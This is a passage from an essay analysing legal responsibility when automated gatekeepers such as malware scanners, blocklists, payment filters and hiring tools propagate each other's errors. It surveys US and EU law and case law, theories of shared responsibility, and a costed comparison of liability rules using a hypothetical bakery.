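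In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers information that lenders, insurers and employers use to make decisions about individuals. Under § 1681s–2 of the U.S. Code, a bank or other firm that supplies such information must not report anything it has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and must promptly correct any error it finds later. If a consumer disputes an item through a credit agency, the supplier must investigate and report any error to every nationwide agency that received the item.

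The person harmed can rarely sue over the original mistake. *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)*, a guide from the law firm Consumer Attorneys, explains that individuals can enforce only the duties that arise after a dispute. *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021), an advocacy report from Protect Borrowers, objects that a supplier can usually avoid a private suit by fixing the error within 30 days of the dispute, however much harm the error has done. Suppliers therefore have little reason to get the data right the first time. The rule does reward quick corrections, and regulators can still enforce the other duties. But a correction within 30 days can be too slow, since the bakery's flag reached two other firms and returned in three days.

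European law can treat the issuer of a score as the decision-maker. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person usually has a right to human review and to contest the result.

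The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it weighted the data. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court as saying that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the opposite ruling would have left a gap in protection, because the bank would have been responsible for a decision it couldn't explain and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

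As a result, the legal duties fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. But Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how much weight banks give the score. In another case, someone would have to establish that weight first.

The test works better for a chain with one dominant score than for a network. Suppose a lender's software reads scores from five agencies and gives each the same weight. There may be no single score that decides the outcome in almost all cases, so under the test none of the agencies has made a decision. The lender's refusal is still an automated decision, but the lender can't explain how the agencies reached their scores, which is the gap the court wanted to close.

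A second ruling, C-203/22, decided in 2025, concerned how much a firm has to explain. An Austrian customer had been denied a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes the result as a balance. The explanation must be good enough for the person to understand and contest the decision, but trade secrets can justify withholding the algorithm itself. The court also suggested that a firm might explain a decision by describing how different data would have changed the result. A gatekeeper that reads others' verdicts could do this by rerunning its decision without them. A customer who learns that the refusal depended on another firm's listing would at least know whom to contact.

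### The aggregator

An aggregator may never examine a case, but it is best placed to track how verdicts spread. VirusTotal, for example, can check when each scanner's flag appeared, so it could warn readers when ten flags probably came from one finding.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the agencies that compile credit files have stricter duties than the firms that supply the data. The U.S. Code requires the agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a suit over a three-week coding error in 2022 that sent wrong scores to lenders. The error spread in one direction, from Equifax to the lenders, rather than in a loop. Because Equifax settled, the case doesn't establish how a court would have divided responsibility between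 the agency and the lenders.

The rules on disputes come close to a recall system for verdicts. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, an agency that receives a dispute must tell the supplier within five business days. It normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete or correct an item that is wrong or that it cannot verify. Three further rules bear on lock-in:

- The agency may not restore a deleted item unless the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must tell the consumer within five business days of doing so.
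- The nationwide agencies must run an automated system through which suppliers can report errors to all of them.
- If the consumer asks, the agency must notify employers that received the item in the past two years and others that received it in the past six months.

The rule on restoring items addresses the problem of the two blocklists that kept relisting a site. The rule on past recipients is the weakest, because the consumer has to name them but may not know who received a report.

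The GDPR requires a firm that corrects or erases personal data to tell every recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A firm that kept no record of where it sent the data can argue that finding the recipients is impossible.

Neither law gives the bakery much protection. The FCRA protects individual consumers, and the GDPR protects data about living people, which can include sole traders. A company whose website appears on a blocklist has no equivalent right to a 30-day investigation or to have recipients notified.

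### The firm that acts on the verdict

The firm that refuses the payment or blocks the site usually has weak evidence about the original accusation but some good evidence of its own. The payment firm could not judge the bakery's script, for example, but it could see two years of ordinary cake orders with no complaints. It would also be among the first to hear from the owner.

Under American credit law, a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied it. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them over it. Neither has to check that the report is right. The applicant learns where to direct a dispute, but the lender or employer can keep relying on the report in the meantime.

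EU law is stricter about credit ratings of companies and governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators told EU authorities not to write rules that could trigger "sole or mechanistic reliance" on ratings, as quoted in Langenbucher's paper. They also made rating agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. No comparable rule requires a browser maker or a payment firm to do more than consult a blocklist.

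### Protection for firms that block

In the United States, a firm that blocks software or a website by mistake has a strong defence in Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One clause protects anyone who, in good faith, restricts access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A second clause, which doesn't mention good faith, protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material. Legislators were thinking mainly of pornography filters, but courts have extended the protection to security software.

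In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), Zango sued Kaspersky for blocking its program as malicious. The program gave people free videos and games in return for showing them advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Kaspersky. It reasoned that antivirus software that fetches updates from a server counts as an online service, and that it gives users the means to block material its maker considers objectionable. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could use such broad legal protection to block its competitors.

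Enigma Software accused Malwarebytes, a rival security firm, of flagging its products to hurt a competitor. Malwarebytes had changed its criteria in 2016 and begun flagging Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a US appeals court held that the legal immunity for filtering software does not protect a firm that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 the court added that "malicious" and "threat" are factual claims that a court can test when one security firm applies them to a rival's product, but it treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion.

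Neither ruling helps the bakery much, because the bakery doesn't compete with the scanner's maker and nobody had a bad motive. MeetingTV has not sued the companies that blocked it, and those companies could rely on Section 230. The argument for this protection is that security firms have to act on uncertain evidence and criminals would readily sue them. But the protection also covers careless blocking. Both court cases involved a firm's own classification, so they leave open whether a firm that imports a list without looking at it has "considered" the material objectionable.

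### The vendor of the model

A vendor that supplies one model to many gatekeepers could detect a pattern that no customer can see, such as the same applicant failing at every employer, but it may not be allowed to look. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American case on hiring software, the court refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the data belong to the employers and sit in separate accounts that Workday is not free to open. That arrangement protects applicants' privacy but prevents the vendor from noticing repeated rejections.

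Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its screening tools and was rejected every time. Strydom reports that the court has let applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only for what its own AI does, not for criteria an employer chose. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It will hear arguments in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a full class action.

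Another case tests whether a hiring score is a kind of credit report. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores job applicants from 0 to 5. They argue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA because it gathers information about people and sells assessments of them. If they are right, applicants would have a right to see their reports and dispute them. The National Law Review points out that applicants would not have to prove that the algorithm was biased. They could claim $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation.

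Eightfold replies that it only makes software. It argues that the FCRA doesn't cover tools that analyse what applicants submit for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It later denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). A TechTarget opinion piece, *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that legislators should set developers' responsibilities and that courts shouldn't stretch a decades-old law to do it. The federal consumer finance regulator said in 2024 that hiring scores could fall under the FCRA, but withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open in October.

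The dispute over where Eightfold's data come from also matters for feedback loops. A tool that imports profiles and assessments from elsewhere can import other systems' mistakes, so applicants have more need of a right to inspect and correct that data than they do with a tool that reads only their CVs. If the plaintiffs can prove that Eightfold imports such data, the comparison with a credit agency is good, but if Eightfold's account is right, the FCRA's rules on gathering and correcting reports fit its product poorly.

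The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. Systems that filter job applications or score people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, and design it for accuracy and human oversight. Firms that supply components must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. Deployers must monitor the system, assign people to oversee it, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

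Two parts of the Act deal with loops fairly directly. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must design it to limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs ("feedback loops"). Providers must also keep monitoring their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. A provider could satisfy that duty with the noise test described earlier. But the Act doesn't define when interaction is relevant, and a provider that doesn't know who reads its scores may conclude that it has nothing to analyse.

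These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary malware scanners and blocklists aren't on the high-risk list, and its credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the rules probably wouldn't cover any of the three gatekeepers in the bakery's case.

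The AI Act also does not let a victim sue for damages. Langenbucher explains that the new Product Liability Directive provides that route, treating software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The victim must normally prove a defect and its link to the harm, but a court can presume either one if proof would be excessively difficult. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

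The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for lost income alone or for discrimination. If a scanner wrongly deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The bakery could not claim for a week of lost orders, nor could a rejected job applicant claim for the rejection. The European Commission proposed another directive on fault-based claims for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in October 2025. Such claims now depend on each country's law.

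### When every firm acted acceptably

These laws mostly apply when one firm has broken a duty, but in a loop, each firm may have acted reasonably. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result.

Responsibility can be difficult to assign when a refusal depends on several blocklists. Suppose a payment firm adds 7 points to a site's risk score for each of 12 blocklists that include it, and refuses any site that scores 70 or more. A harmless site on all 12 lists scores 84, and would still have scored 77 if any one list had left it out. Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, none of the 12 lists caused the refusal. The payment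 firm did, but it can argue in its defence that all 12 lists included the site.

Thompson proposed holding each person responsible if their act or failure to act contributed to the result, unless they were excusably ignorant or under compulsion. They need not have been able to cause or prevent the result alone. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole group, because that excuses each member.

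This works well for the bakery, because it allows responsibility to change over time. On Wednesday the payment firm had a fair excuse, since it had no reason to doubt the blocklist. After the owner's call on Friday, it had a specific reason to look again. The scanner's makers have a weaker excuse for Thursday's increase, because they chose to count payment refusals as evidence without asking whether their own flags might have caused some of them.

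The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and a slow response to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum described three obstacles to accountability besides many hands: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and allowing firms to own software without accepting liability. Her proposed remedies included strict liability, under which the maker of defective software pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. Victims would then not have to work out which of many people made the mistake.

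Within a single organisation, someone can order an investigation. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that many systems now depend on several companies connected by flows of data, with nobody in charge of the whole. Each company can see little beyond its direct suppliers and customers, a limit that Cobbe and her colleagues call the "accountability horizon". A few large providers also serve many customers and can set terms that leave most of the responsibility with those customers.

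The payment firm could not see that the blocklist had copied the scanner, but this only partly excuses it. It could have asked the blocklist's operator for its sources before connecting, or bought from an operator that discloses them. A small shop that installs a standard fraud filter doesn't have that bargaining power. It makes sense to expect more from the firms that set the terms, and to require them to disclose what their customers can't find out.

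### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Langenbucher reaches a different conclusion from Nissenbaum, but about different firms. The "AI-gatekeepers" in the paper's title are auditors and certification bodies that check AI systems, not automated systems that decide who gets through. Economists have argued that such firms will take the right amount of care if they must pay for every failure they miss. Langenbucher thinks this does not work for AI, at least for now.

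Strict liability for auditors would often fall on firms that are not best able to prevent the harm, and they would respond by recommending excessive precautions. The standards are also unsettled. Accountants know what "going concern" means, but experts still disagree about "fairness" and "explainability", so an auditor could not predict what a court would call a failure. Auditors usually see only part of a system and answer a narrow question, while the public reads their certificate as approval of the whole product.

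The paper's main example is the scandal over breast implants that the French manufacturer PIP filled with industrial silicone. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and did not discover the fraud. The EU court ruled in 2017 that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the products, and left compensation to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. A website owner whose case involves firms in several countries could face similar uncertainty.

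Langenbucher instead proposes that auditors publish their testing methods and standards, and give each system a short certificate or score that doesn't reveal trade secrets. Auditors would have to be accredited and independent of their clients. Each client would have a body similar to an audit committee, with members who can translate between engineers, lawyers and managers.

Parts of this argument apply to automated gatekeepers. Strict liability for a "wrong" hiring score would be hard to apply, because there is no agreed standard of correctness. A malware verdict can be checked, because the bakery's script either steals card numbers or does not. An auditor who fears liability demands too many precautions, whereas a scanner vendor liable only for false positives would probably flag too little.

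Requiring gatekeepers to publish their methods would help with loops if they had to include which outside verdicts they read and how much weight they give them. Someone could then estimate the loop gain before anything went wrong. But transparency alone would explain the bakery owner's loss without compensating for it, so there is a stronger case for adding it to some form of liability than for using it as a replacement.

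### Three rules and one loop

Suppose the browser warning costs the bakery $300 a day from Tuesday, day 2, and the refused card payments cost another $700 a day from Wednesday. On day 10 the scanner's staff examine the script and withdraw their flag. But the payment firm's refusal still counts in the scanner's formula, so the flag returns the next day. The owner doesn't get all three firms to clear the site together until the end of day 40. By then the bakery has lost $38,300.

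| Rule | The bakery's losses | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| The first issuer pays | $38,300 | The scanner's maker |
| Whoever acts must verify first | Nothing if the checks work | The bakery, if the checks fail |
| Everyone passes on corrections | $8,300 | The bakery |

Making the first issuer pay gives the scanner's maker a strong reason to be careful. If it issues 1,000 such flags a month and 10 are wrong, it owes $383,000. Having a person check every flag at $30 each would cost $30,000 and would pay for itself by catching just one of the ten errors.

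But $30,000 of the bakery's loss came after day 10, when the maker had already found its mistake. The maker is at fault for some of that loss, since its formula restored the flag, but the other firms also kept their blocks and would have no reason to hurry to lift them if somebody else paid. The rule also discourages useful warnings. If the scanner is 90% sure that a site is malicious, flagging it would cost the maker $3,830 on average, while the people it protects pay the maker nothing extra. The first issuer may also have been deceived, as in the attack on MahsaAlert.

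A duty to verify would stop both the spread and the loop, because no service could count another's verdict without its own evidence. But it would be extremely wasteful. If 70 services each checked the scanner's 1,000 monthly flags at $30 per flag, they would spend $2.1 million a month repeating work that the scanner's maker could do once for $30,000. Many unsafe sites would disappear before the services finished checking them, and services that license the same detection engine would repeat the same error.

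Checking before acting makes more sense for slow decisions with lasting effects, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or closing a merchant's account. Fast systems could block first and check afterwards. The payment firm would not need a malware laboratory to check, because its own records of the bakery's customers would give it a reason to lift the refusal.

A shared duty to pass on corrections costs the least. If the blocklist and the payment firm had cleared the site on day 10, the bakery would have lost $8,300, or 78% less. The firms would need to record where each verdict came from and who received it, as the GDPR and the FCRA already require in part. They would also need to follow the FCRA's rule against restoring a deleted item without a fresh basis, because otherwise the loop would bring back the scanner's flag.

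Corrections can also be wrong. A criminal who got one scanner to clear a dangerous site would benefit if every other gatekeeper followed within the hour. A correction should therefore cancel only the verdicts that relied on the withdrawn verdict, and a gatekeeper with its own evidence should keep its listing.

The third rule is the best one to apply to everyone because it costs little and doesn't slow the response to real threats. But it gives firms no reason to look for errors. Issuers should therefore also pay for losses caused by careless checking, and any firm that ignores a correction should pay for the losses from then on. In the bakery's case, the payment firm and the blocklist's operator would each have owed money for losses from day 11, and the scanner's maker for losses caused by restoring its own flag.

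That leaves the first $8,300 unassigned if the scanner's maker took reasonable care and still made a mistake. The bakery could bear the loss as bad luck, but it gains much less from the system than the firms that run it. The firms could instead pay into a common fund. If ten in every 1,000 flags were such errors, the fund would need $83 per flag, or about $28 from each of the three firms.
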